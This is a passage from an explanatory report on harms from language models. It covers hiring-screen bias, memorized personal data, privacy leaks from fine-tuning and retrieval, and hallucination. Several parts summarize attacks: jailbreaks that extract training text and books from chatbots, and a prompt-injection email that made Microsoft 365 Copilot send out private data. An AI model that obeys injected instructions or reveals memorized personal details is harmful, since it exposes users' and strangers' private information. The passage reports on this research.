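For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American firms. The share of applicants rejected by every firm they applied to matched what independent decisions would produce. This suggests that the shared vendor made a difference, but the economists had designed their résumés to be equally appealing. Real applicants vary in ability, and even employers who decide independently will tend to reject the weakest ones. Bommasani's team had no separate measure of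 ability, so they could not tell how much of the excess rejection was justified.

The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's classifiers. At least 52 classifiers recommended each applicant, but people do not apply for every job. When the researchers simulated applications to positions connected to an applicant's actual choices, the applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1 percent. Ten would have been enough if the classifiers' decisions had been independent.

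The study also found racial disparities that the overall average hid. American regulators scrutinize a hiring procedure when it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the screens recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test. Bommasani and colleagues also tested each position separately, and 10.6 percent of positions failed the test for Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

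The disparities arose even though the games included no questions about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each classifier. Removing names from résumés may also leave a language model's decisions biased, since other details can indicate a person's group. Failing the four-fifths test does not by itself prove illegal discrimination. Vendors also face lawsuits, including a class action against Workday that Yildirim mentions in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (2026).

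### How shared screening can help

The number of vacancies limits hiring under any system, so some applicants can be rejected everywhere without fewer people finding work overall. Kim and colleagues simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 employers, each with one vacancy. Applicants preferred some employers to others, and language models ranked the applicants. When all the employers used the same model, the applicants it ranked highest received many offers and could choose among them. The people who found jobs therefore ended up with employers they liked more than when the employers used different models.

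Shared screening also reduced the advantage of sending many applications. When employers ranked applicants at random, someone who applied to all 30 was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, but only about twice as likely when all the employers used the same model. This could help people who have less time to apply for jobs.

Employers' results depended on the model. The measure was how often the market hired the applicants whom human raters scored highest. Among the arrangements with language models, results were worst when all employers used the same randomly chosen model. Employers did best with recent models from five different companies, even though these models agreed with one another more than randomly selected ones did. The recent models' greater accuracy apparently outweighed the loss of variety.

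Kim and colleagues found a benefit to applicants, but they calculated satisfaction only among people who found jobs, and half of all applicants found none under any arrangement. Their simulation also covered only one round of hiring. If the shared model is biased against older people, the same people could be rejected again in the next round, while they would be more likely to get a chance if employers screened applicants in different ways.

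### Stereotypes formed during use

A hiring tool can also develop a bias that its model did not have before. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a psychological experiment in which a player fills jobs in an imaginary city. In each of 40 rounds, the player chooses among four applicants, one from each of the invented Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki groups, and then learns whether the hire succeeded. The player tries to make as many successful hires as possible, without knowing that every applicant has a 90 percent chance of success in every job.

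The jobs fall into four types, which differ in how much competence and warmth people associate with them. Doctors are high in both and janitors low in both. To measure how strongly a player sorts groups into different types of job, Wu and colleagues used the index

$$SI=2-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{g}H(p_g),\qquad H(p_g)=-\sum_{j}p_{gj}\log_2 p_{gj}$$

averaged over repeated games. Here $p_{gj}$ is the share of group $g$'s hires that are in job type $j$. The index is 0 if each group's hires are spread evenly over the four types and 2 if each group gets only one type. It is 1 if each group's hires are split equally between two types.

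Random assignment scored 0.25, because 40 hires rarely spread out perfectly evenly by chance. Human players scored 0.84, and the most advanced models from each family averaged 1.39. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 1.83. Newer and larger models sorted the groups more strongly than their predecessors. They also tended to do better on BBQ, a standard test for stereotypes in question answering, so a good BBQ score did not mean a model would avoid forming new stereotypes.

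The bias comes from repeating early successes. If the first Tufa doctor does well, the model keeps hiring Tufa doctors and learns little about how the other groups would perform. In most cases, each group's jobs varied widely between games, about as much as they did for human players, which suggests the models formed the stereotypes during the game. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4 without written reasoning. It strongly sorted groups into particular jobs and did so more consistently across games, so associations with the invented names or the order of the applicants may have influenced it.

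In the basic game, sorting the groups restricts which jobs each group can get but does not reduce the number of successful hires, so an instruction to maximise successes does not discourage it. When Wu and colleagues gave the groups different chances of success, sorting also left the models with little information about which group was best for each job. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly named the best group for a job 26 percent of the time, barely better than guessing among four. Doubling the number of rounds did not improve their accuracy.

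A real hiring tool would form stereotypes this way only if it kept a record of earlier hires and their results. The game also gives immediate feedback and very little information about each applicant. In a similar task about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education reduced the index by an average of 0.70. Adding irrelevant details, such as hair colour and tattoo shape, reduced it by 0.42.

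General instructions to be fair had mixed results. Making diversity an explicit part of the goal worked much better and brought almost every model except Gemini below the score for random assignment. However, Wu and colleagues found that enforcing diversity can reduce the number of successful hires if groups actually differ in their chances of success, for example because of unequal education.

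## Personal data memorized in pretraining

Language models memorize some of their pretraining text word for word. To reveal someone's phone number, a model usually must have memorized that number, which may appear in only one or two documents. This differs from learning a stereotype, which a model can pick up from thousands of documents about different people. Training a model as an assistant makes it much less likely to reproduce memorized text, but can leave that text in the weights.

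### Why prediction leads to storage

Pretraining adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th token of a document. The loss is lowest when the model gives every actual next token a probability of 1. For most sentences, a model can get closer to this by learning grammar and general facts, but no general rule predicts the digits of a phone number. If each digit is one token and the model considers all ten digits equally likely, a ten-digit number adds 10 log 10, or about 23, to the loss. To do much better, the model has to store something about that number. Every time the number reappears, training pushes the weights towards it again, and training on other text in between may undo some of the change.

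*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that a model can memorize individual passages even if, on average, it predicts new text almost as well as its training text. GPT-2's average loss, for example, was only about 10 percent lower on its training text than on new text. Many researchers had doubted that large models memorized much because this difference was so small.

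### Memorizing, extracting and guessing

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization from extraction. A model has memorized a passage if its weights store the passage in some form, and testers extract the passage if they get the model to reproduce it in its outputs. Testers cannot extract everything a model has memorized, so a failed attempt does not prove that the model hasn't memorized a passage.

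A model can also output correct personal data by guessing. Many email addresses consist of a first name, a last name and a common domain, so a model may produce someone's real address even if that address was not in its training data.

In the standard test for extraction, testers give the model 50 tokens of known training text and check whether it produces exactly the next 50, which is about 37 words. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) chose this length in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* by comparing a large training collection with news articles written after it was completed. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

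Shorter matches are weak evidence of memorization. In Cooper's hypothetical example, a book and a model's paragraph about a man rinsing a kettle both contain the words "two cups on the table", a phrase any fluent writer of English could produce by chance. Cooper criticizes a study that counted matches of only five words as evidence that models had memorized books. Cooper estimates that the study's method generates about 100 times as much text as the book contains, which creates many opportunities for chance matches.

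Most personal details are much shorter than 50 tokens, so tests for them need a different standard, based on how easily a model could guess the detail. The chance of guessing ten random digits is one in ten billion, so a correct phone number is strong evidence of memorization unless the prompt reveals part of it.

### The first counts

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had GPT-2 generate a large amount of text, selected 1,800 samples that seemed likely to be memorized, and checked them against the training data with OpenAI's help. They confirmed that 604 were memorized, many of them news, log files and licences. Outside the news samples, 46 samples named individuals. Contact details appeared in 32 samples, half of them for private individuals. One sample contained a person's full name, address, email address, phone number and fax number.

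That person had posted the details online as a contact for a software project. Carlini and colleagues still consider the output a breach of privacy, because it reveals the details in a setting unrelated to the project. GPT-2 also reproduced some text that website owners had since deleted, so deleting a page does not remove its contents from a model already trained on it.

The count of 604 is a minimum, since the researchers checked only a small selection of outputs. For a better estimate, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave GPT-Neo models the openings of passages from their training data, an 825-gigabyte public collection called the Pile. The model with 1.3 billion weights produced the next 50 tokens for about 40 percent of the passages. A GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on other text, did so for about 6 percent, mostly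 number sequences and common phrases, so guessing explains only a small part of the 40 percent.

The sample deliberately included many heavily repeated passages, so 40 percent is far above the share of the whole collection that the model had memorized. The researchers estimated that the largest model, with 6 billion weights, had memorized at least 1 percent of the collection. The sample was better suited to measuring what increases memorization. Each tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points to the extracted share, and passages that appeared more often in the training data were easier to extract. The largest model also completed more passages when given longer prompts, 65 percent after a 450-token opening compared with 33 percent after a 50-token one, so a test with short prompts can miss much of what a model has memorized.

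### Repetition and timing

Repeated passages may also be simpler than others, and so easier to predict. To separate the effects of repetition and simplicity, in *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted texts into the training data and randomly chose how often each appeared, from never to 256 times. They trained models with 1 or 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens.

When texts were inserted the same number of times, models trained on the larger collection generally memorized less, because the inserted text made up a smaller share of their training data. The larger models needed fewer copies to memorize a text. These two effects work against each other as developers increase both model size and the amount of training data.

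Wei and colleagues found that memorization also depends on when in pretraining a text appears. A model trained on the inserted texts only in the first quarter of pretraining had forgotten them by the end, while one trained on them only in the last quarter memorized more than one trained on them throughout. They recommend placing sensitive data early. However, they tested timing only on models with 1 billion weights, and larger models may forget less.

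Some of the inserted texts were invented biographies with details such as a birthplace, birthday and email address. When a biography appeared 16 times in the training data, the 8-billion-weight model trained on the smaller collection identified a missing detail with almost 100 percent accuracy if the prompt supplied most of the others. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the person's name. Someone who already knows a lot about a person can therefore learn more from the model than a stranger can.

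Models trained on reworded versions of the biographies still revealed the personal details. When the biographies were repeated many times, the larger model trained on reworded versions recalled details from a name alone better than the model trained on exact copies. Developers who remove only exact duplicates may therefore leave much of the risk in place.

### How much personal data models reproduce

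Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) measured memorized personal data directly in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*. They estimate that the Pile contains 12.6 million email addresses, counting repeats. They checked by hand 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) from the Pile. They gave Pythia models, which had trained on the Pile, up to 80 tokens of the text preceding each item.

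The model with 6.9 billion weights reproduced 13.6 percent of the items exactly, and one with 160 million weights reproduced 2.7 percent. The larger model reproduced 19.6 percent of the email addresses and 14.2 percent of the IP addresses, but only 6 of the 142 phone numbers. Some of the IP addresses may belong to servers rather than people.

These figures may include correct guesses. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, ran a similar test in 32 languages and measured how much of each answer the prompt already contained:

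$$c(s,p)=\frac{\text{length of the longest string shared by } s \text{ and } p}{\text{length of } s}$$

Here $s$ is the personal detail and $p$ is the prompt. If the prompt mentions someone named Keller and the part of the email address before the @ sign is "mkeller", the overlap for that part is 6/7, or 0.86.

The largest model Luo and colleagues tested, with 13 billion weights, reproduced 1.08 percent of email addresses and 0.23 percent of phone numbers. The overlap between prompt and address averaged 0.90 for the addresses it got right and 0.50 for the rest. When the researchers counted only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a nearly identical number, such as the same office's fax line. When the prompt gave a name and asked for an address, about 80 percent of the correct answers were Gmail addresses, most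 of which closely matched the name. The model could also produce addresses not in its training data.

Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies greatly overestimated memorization. Their method may overcorrect, because it excludes addresses that a model could have guessed, even if the model also memorized them. The two studies also used different models and training data, so guessing may not account for the whole gap between 19.6 and 1.08 percent. Subramani and colleagues did not measure overlap, so the true rate for Pythia is uncertain.

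A model that correctly guesses a person's address reveals the same information as one that memorized it. But deleting the address from the training data would not stop a model from guessing it.

### Without an attempt to extract

Most of these tests prompt a model with text or clues that could help it recall the answer. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, also used prompts made of ordinary sentences that do not occur in the training data. They tested three open models, including the 32-billion-parameter base version of Olmo 3, and searched each model's training text for every output.

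When the prompt was an ordinary sentence, at most 0.03 percent of outputs were copies of at least 50 tokens from a training document. When the prompt was the opening of a training document, 0.14 to 0.52 percent were. With no prompt or one common word, the models often reproduced about as much training text as with those openings, and Olmo 3 reproduced more. Most of this text was licences, computer code and templates that appear many times in the training data. This suggests that models rarely recite a private document by accident, although the study did not count personal details separately.

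One of the three models was made by training another of them on 30 billion more tokens, mostly Danish. The extra training only modestly reduced the copying of long passages from the original English collection. This seems to conflict with the forgetting that Wei and colleagues observed, but a third of the additional text came from the original collection and may have reinforced what the model had memorized.

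### What chat training changes

The standard test rarely works on a chatbot because, when given half a passage, it tends to reply to the passage or decline the request instead of continuing the text. Nasr and colleagues compared the outputs of gpt-3.5-turbo, then a model behind ChatGPT, with nine terabytes of public web text, because OpenAI does not publish its training data. Only 0.02 percent of the tokens the model generated belonged to a copied passage of at least 50 tokens, compared with 0.85 percent for a presumably similar OpenAI model without the chat training.

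An attack that bypassed the chat training made the model produce training text about 150 times as often as it normally did. For $200, the attack recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of 15,000 outputs checked for personal data, 16.9 percent contained details that also appeared in the web text, including contact details for dozens of people. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal data, 85.8 percent contained real data.

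Those rates apply to a model that the researchers had deliberately pushed out of its normal behaviour, so they do not measure the risk in an ordinary conversation. The method also failed on the other production models they tried. But the model could not have produced so many exact passages unless its weights still stored them. Chat training had made the model less likely to produce the text without removing it. This fits Yahia and colleagues' finding that post-training barely changes the weights of smaller models. Cooper notes that further fine-tuning can also make a model produce memorized text again.

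Nasr and colleagues conclude that gpt-3.5-turbo had memorized a great deal, although it would have seemed safer than any other model in the study, including much smaller ones, if judged by its normal replies alone.

### Books as a measuring instrument

Outsiders do not know which private documents a commercial model trained on, but they can check its output against a published book. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They had chosen most of the books because an open Llama model had memorized them well. Their score was

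$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{words recovered in long, nearly exact passages}}{\text{words in the book}}$$

A passage counted only if it contained at least 100 matching words, a much stricter standard than the usual 50 tokens. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals.

| Model | Jailbreak used | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage |
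|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words |

Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers used different settings for each model, partly to avoid output filters. The table therefore does not rank the models by risk. GPT-4.1 scored low because it refused to continue after the first chapter, so it may have stored more of the book than its score indicates.

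Results also varied greatly between books. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more than 94 percent of four books, but most attempts across the four models recovered 10 percent or less. To check whether the method simply produced false matches, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published after the models' training data ended. None of the models could continue even its opening.

The results show that whole books can remain in a model's weights after chat training, even when the finished product also has filters. They are much weaker evidence about private people's data. A famous novel probably appears in the training data many times, in full copies and quotations, while a private person's address may appear once. Repetition strongly affects memorization, so these books are close to a worst case. But a low score for books would not prove that personal data is safe either, because a leaked phone number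 can do harm even without 100 words of surrounding text.

### What chatbots connect with a name

Researchers cannot search the training data of recent commercial models, so they have mostly tested whether a chatbot can state facts about a person. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) audited eight models and found that they confidently produced personal details about well-known people. For everyday people, the clearest results concern GPT-4o, by then an older OpenAI model. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) found in two studies, with 458 participants in total, that GPT-4o predicted 11 of 50 personal features with at least 60 percent accuracy.

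This is weak evidence of memorization. A name often suggests a person's gender or native language, and for a feature with only two possible values, 60 percent is little better than chance. Staufer and colleagues therefore also tested invented names, for which the model can have no stored facts, to find its default answers.

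## New privacy leaks from fine-tuning, retrieval and stored chats

Fine-tuning a chatbot that rarely reveals personal data can make it reveal more, because data from earlier training can become easier to extract. Companies may also add new private data by fine-tuning the model on customer records, connecting it to their documents or storing what users type. Removing a person's details from the pretraining text would stop the model from memorizing them there, but would not affect records that a company adds later.

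### Recovering forgotten email addresses

Much of the research uses the Enron archive, which a regulator made public and which contains about 500,000 emails from employees of the American energy company. In *The Janus Interface*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 models on text from the archive and then on Wikipedia articles, until the models could hardly ever supply a person's email address. They then fine-tuned the models on 30 pairs of names and addresses from the archive and asked them for other people's addresses. The largest model's success rate rose from 0.11 percent to 35 percent.

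Many Enron addresses combine a person's name with the company's domain, so the model could have learned the format and guessed. For addresses at other domains, the success rate reached only 3.7 percent. The examples also strongly influenced the answers. When they were all Yahoo addresses, nearly 90 percent of the addresses the model produced were too.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's public service. After fine-tuning on ten examples, the model gave the correct address for 699 of 1,000 people, while prompts meant to bypass its safety training recovered none. A Llama 2 model gave no correct addresses even after 100 examples, perhaps because Meta had left the archive out of its training data. This suggests that recovery depends on a model's earlier training data, but the two models differ in many other ways. The researchers also had to rely on earlier work for the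 claim that GPT-3.5 was trained on the archive.

### Separating memory from guessing

*Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) controlled for guessing more carefully. The researchers trained six models, with roughly 0.1 to 4 billion weights, on 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron archive, then on Wikipedia text, which made the addresses harder to recover. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on examples it had generated itself, without giving it any real private records. The table shows how many of 100 test addresses each model supplied, averaged over three runs of the fine-tuning.

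| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 23% | 40% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 42% | 63% |
| GPT-2 Large | 55% | 72% |
| OPT 1.3B | 21% | 30% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52% | 58% |
| Qwen3 4B | 40% | 53% |

For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of GPT-2 Medium in the same way but left out the 100 test addresses. This copy still got 13 percent right by guessing. They then gave it the same weight changes that had raised the other copy's score from 42 to 63 percent. Its score stayed at 13 percent, so the changes had not simply made the model better at guessing.

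The control is imperfect because Li and colleagues calculated those changes for the model that had seen the addresses, and the changes may have suited the other copy less well. Repeating the whole procedure on that copy would have been a stronger test.

The correct test addresses in some of the generated examples do not explain the whole effect. Recovery still rose by 15 percentage points in GPT-2 Medium and 14 in GPT-2 Large when the examples were about invented people and contained none of the test addresses. Fine-tuning may restore the general skill of matching a name with an address, which makes many individual addresses accessible. Chen and colleagues had found something similar inside GPT-2 Small. Training on Wikipedia left the model's internal representations of the name-and-address pairs largely intact except in the last layer, and fine-tuning on a few pairs restored that layer.

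The method works much less well when the name gives no clue to the address. In their main test, Li and colleagues derived the names from the addresses, so "alice.smith" became Alice Smith. In another test, they paired invented names with random 12-character addresses. The model recalled 95 percent of these addresses at first but only 1 percent after training on other text, and fine-tuning brought back almost none. Phone numbers are also hard to predict from a name, so this method would probably recover few of them.

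An earlier version of the method also raised recovery by less than one point for addresses outside Enron's domain. Fine-tuning had almost no effect after unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget particular data. The score rose from 71.0 to 71.3 percent in one such model and stayed at 32 percent in another. However, the researchers tried only one unlearning method, on one small model.

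### Effects on other people's data

Training on one person's data can change whether a model reveals someone else's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, using each address once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They saved the model after every 10% of training and gave each saved version 25,000 prompts taken from web text.

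Some addresses did not appear in the model's outputs soon after it trained on them, but appeared later. These delayed cases made up as much as a third of the memorized addresses in these experiments. Later training text containing the same name usually caused them. The researchers found 177 delayed cases, removed the text that overlapped with the names in those addresses, and repeated that part of the training. All but 10 of the addresses then stopped appearing. An audit straight after one training stage can therefore miss data that a later stage will expose.

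Adding more people to the training data also increased the risk for those already included. Borkar and colleagues trained ten models on growing shares of the addresses, from 10 percent to all of them. The model trained on half of the addresses revealed 57, and the one trained on all of them revealed 283. Addresses from the original 10 percent became up to about 7.5 times as likely to appear. Some of this increase may come from guessing, since a model trained on more addresses in one format is better at generating other real ones.

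Deletion also had an unexpected effect. When the researchers deleted every address the model had revealed and repeated the fine-tuning from the start, the new model revealed addresses that the old one had not. The same prompts stopped producing addresses only after four rounds of deletion. Repeating the fine-tuning without deleting anything exposed fewer new addresses, so chance differences between training runs do not explain the result. The original model could already predict the newly exposed addresses easily, which suggests that they were close to being extractable from the beginning. A company that honours a deletion request by retraining should therefore also test whether the new model reveals other people's data.

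### The dispute over memorized books

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 books left out of the fine-tuning data. They report that the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of a book, even when the fine-tuning had used only novels by another author, Haruki Murakami.

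The percentage comes from a measure of coverage:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{words of the book in any matching run of at least 5 words}}{\text{words in the book}}$$

The researchers generated 100 outputs for each passage of 300 to 500 words and counted a word as covered if it was part of a match in any of them. They excluded matching phrases of five or more words that were already in the summary.

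Besides objecting to five-word matches, Cooper argues that the summaries revealed too much. They were about half as long as the passages and kept their names, events and order. In Cooper's invented example, a book contains the words "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", and a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh. A good model could write the same eight words from the summary alone, and the measure would count them as memorized.

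To find out how often this happens, Cooper recommends running the same test on books published after the models' training ended. Liu and colleagues did not do this, but as a control they fine-tuned the models on computer-generated stories instead of real books. They reported very little extraction, although GPT-4o still scored 19.4 percent on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Cooper points out that if such a score means almost nothing was extracted in the control, it cannot mean that nearly a fifth of a book was extracted in the main experiment.

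The current version of the paper does not cite Cooper's critique, but it includes information that Cooper had found missing. When Liu and colleagues compared a book with outputs written for an unrelated book, coverage averaged 11 percent. In the main experiments, it averaged 35 percent when the models had trained on the same author's other books and 49 percent when they had trained on a different author. Chance matches therefore explain only part of the result. This comparison does not address Cooper's concern about the summaries, though, because a summary of an unrelated book contains the wrong names and events.

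In a further test, there was almost no correlation between how much a summary overlapped with its passage and the length of the longest match. This is good evidence that the summaries did not produce the long matches, but it does not show where the short ones came from.

The paper now also reports how long the matches were. In the tests with a different author, 77 percent of the covered words were in runs of 5 to 9 words, and 5.6 percent were in runs of at least 50. Coverage averaged 49 percent, so the long runs made up roughly 3 percent of a book. The headline figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much the models had memorized.

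The fine-tuned GPT-4o did, however, reproduce much of a few famous books. In runs of at least 50 words, it reproduced 69 percent of *Coraline* and 44 percent each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. The longest run from any of the three fine-tuned models was more than 460 words. Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine extraction and considers it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal large amounts of memorized text in commercial models.

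However, Cooper doubts that such output could replace buying the book. The passages come in pieces among other text, and someone needs the book to write the summaries and put the pieces in order. Cooper estimates that generating the outputs for GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500.

Llama 3.1 405B gives the most useful result for tracing a flaw through the stages, because Meta released both its base and post-trained versions. Coverage reached 92 percent in the base model, fell to between 10.5 and 24.5 percent after post-training, and rose to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent after fine-tuning on Murakami. These figures are probably all too high because of the five-word measure, and some of the final rise may come from learning to write like a novelist. But the base model produced runs of up to 2,680 words, which could not be chance. We would expect this pattern if post-training suppressed memorized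 text and fine-tuning made it accessible again.

### Names in a company's training examples

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records may add private data that was not in the pretraining data. For instance, a hospital might train a model to write follow-up plans from patient records that contain names, even though the plans need not include any.

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. The researchers gave each model the 50 tokens preceding a name and checked whether it supplied the name, before and after fine-tuning. In some tests they also gave it the name's first letter.

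The base models had never seen these private records, but each still produced about 900 to 3,300 names that appeared in them. Common names are easy to guess, so testing only the fine-tuned model would have greatly exaggerated the leak. For Llama 3.2 3B, the number rose from 945 to 4,803 after fine-tuning on the records, which is hard to explain unless the model learned something from them. For the 1-billion-weight version, the number fell from 1,940 to 1,604.

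The stricter count, which required the right name in the right place, also gave mixed results. With the first letter given, fine-tuning raised the count from 25 to 91 for the 1-billion-weight Llama and lowered it from 83 to 48 for an 8-billion-weight one. Fine-tuning therefore does not always increase this kind of leak, so a company would need to test its own model.

Repetition predicted memorization less well than it does in pretraining. How often a name occurred in the records explained less than 24 percent of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorized them only when the researchers used much larger training steps. Szep and colleagues suggest that the surrounding text and whether the name helps with the task matter more than frequency.

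### Documents and connected accounts

A product can also reveal private text that its model has not memorized. With retrieval, the model can copy or summarize anything in a document that the software fetches. If the software fetches a file that the user has no right to see, the answer may reveal its contents, and tests for memorization would not detect the problem.

An early case was Lee Luda, a chatbot that the South Korean company Scatter Lab launched in December 2020. The company had collected private messages through its relationship-advice apps. Some users found real names and addresses in the chatbot's replies. In 2021, South Korea's privacy regulator found that the company had trained the chatbot on these messages and that the chatbot chose its replies from a database of about 100 million sentences taken from them. A reply could therefore repeat a real person's message even if the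 model had not memorized it.

Retrieval from public sources can expose people too, because it gathers details that are individually hard to find. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, asked ChatGPT's research tool for the name of a particular person's cat, and it found the name in a public comment on a web page. Websites often ask for a pet's name when someone tries to recover a lost password, so the answer could help someone take over an account.

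Assistants connected to email and files can also leak private data, because they read text from strangers as well as their user's documents. A stranger's email can contain instructions, and the assistant may follow them as if they came from the user. If the assistant can also send messages or open web addresses, those instructions can make it send private data out of the account.

In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security had found that a single email could make the assistant send out private information without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. The risk came from how the parts of the product were connected, since the same model in a chat window with no access to email would have had nothing to send.

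Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers pay too little attention to such leaks. They reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92 percent dealt with memorized training data or with protecting conversations directly, for example through encryption. Less than 8 percent dealt with leaks through assistants, guesses about people's private characteristics or the gathering of scattered public details.

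### Stored and shared chats

Users often type things into a chatbot that they would not publish, and the company may store the conversation for years. Mireshghallah and Li describe the rules as they stood in late 2025. Anthropic had just extended storage from 30 days to five years for consumers who did not opt out of training on their chats. OpenAI could train on a whole conversation if the user rated an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if the user had opted out of training. ChatGPT's "Temporary Chat" kept conversations for up to 30 days.

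Deleting a chat did not always remove it. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumers' conversations, including deleted ones, as evidence in a lawsuit. The order applied to millions of people with no connection to the case.

Stored conversations can become public without any error by the model. In 2025, search engines indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Users had pressed a share button, which created a public web page for the conversation. Someone who meant to show a chat to one friend could therefore expose it to anyone who searched for the right words. Changing Grok's training would not have prevented this, because the leak came from the sharing feature.

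If the company uses stored chats for training, a later model may also memorize a phone number that a user types today.

### One email address at each stage

In this invented example, Rosa Lindqvist put her email address on a sports club's website, and several other sites copied the page. A developer includes the copies in a base model's pretraining text. When given the words that come before the address on the page, the model produces the correct address in 30 of 100 trials. The address contains a random number, so the model is unlikely to have guessed it.

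After post-training, the chatbot declines to give Rosa's address in all 100 trials. An insurance company then fine-tunes it on letters to customers. Rosa is not one of those customers and the letters do not contain her address, but the model now produces it in 8 of 100 trials. The model must therefore have still stored the address from pretraining.

A year later, Rosa buys a policy and gives the insurer her new address. The insurer connects the chatbot to its customer files but forgets to restrict who can see them. When another customer with a similar name asks about a claim, the software fetches Rosa's file and the chatbot includes her new address in its answer. This happens every time the software fetches her file, even though the address isn't in the model's weights. Correcting the access settings would stop this leak but would not affect the old address.

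An employee investigating the complaint shares a link to the conversation with a colleague, and a search engine indexes the page. The new address is now public, even if the insurer shuts down the chatbot. If a developer later collects that page for pretraining, the next model may memorize the new address, as the first model memorized the old one.

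## Why models state falsehoods with confidence

Some of a language model's false statements repeat errors in its training text. Others appear nowhere in that text, and a model can produce them even if all of the text is true. Researchers call plausible false statements hallucinations. Post-training removes many of them, but it can also reward guessing and leave a model more confident than its accuracy justifies.

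### An error copied from old papers

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is nonsense, though it sounds like a laboratory technique. Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that covers problems in published research, reported that a Russian chemist noticed it in a scientific paper in 2022. The software engineer Alexander Magazinov found it in several more papers and suggested that it may have come from a 1959 article printed in two columns. In that article, "vegetative" stands directly opposite "electron microscopy", so software that reads straight across the page would join the words.

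*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traces the phrase to two papers from the 1950s whose digital copies had merged the columns in this way. The phrase also appeared in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, probably because of a separate mistake. The Farsi word for "vegetative" differs by a single dot from the word for "scanning", and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained the phrase.

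To test whether language models had learned the nonsense phrase, the researchers gave them extracts from the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it years later. After comparing what is known about the models' training data, the researchers concluded that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl, a very large public archive of web pages.

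This is good evidence that the later models had learned the phrase, but weaker evidence of where they learned it. GPT-3 is much larger than GPT-2, and larger models memorize more rare text, so different training data may not be the whole explanation. The test also shows only that the models could complete a passage from a paper, not that they would recommend the technique to someone who asked about microscopes.

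Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that post-training reduces some copied errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Obscure errors are probably harder to remove because fewer people recognise them. For example, when Retraction Watch asked the publisher Elsevier about a paper containing "vegetative electron microscopy", a spokesperson said the journal's editor was content with the wording. Elsevier later issued a correction.

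### Why true text can still lead to errors

Kalai and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. It probably didn't copy all three from web pages.

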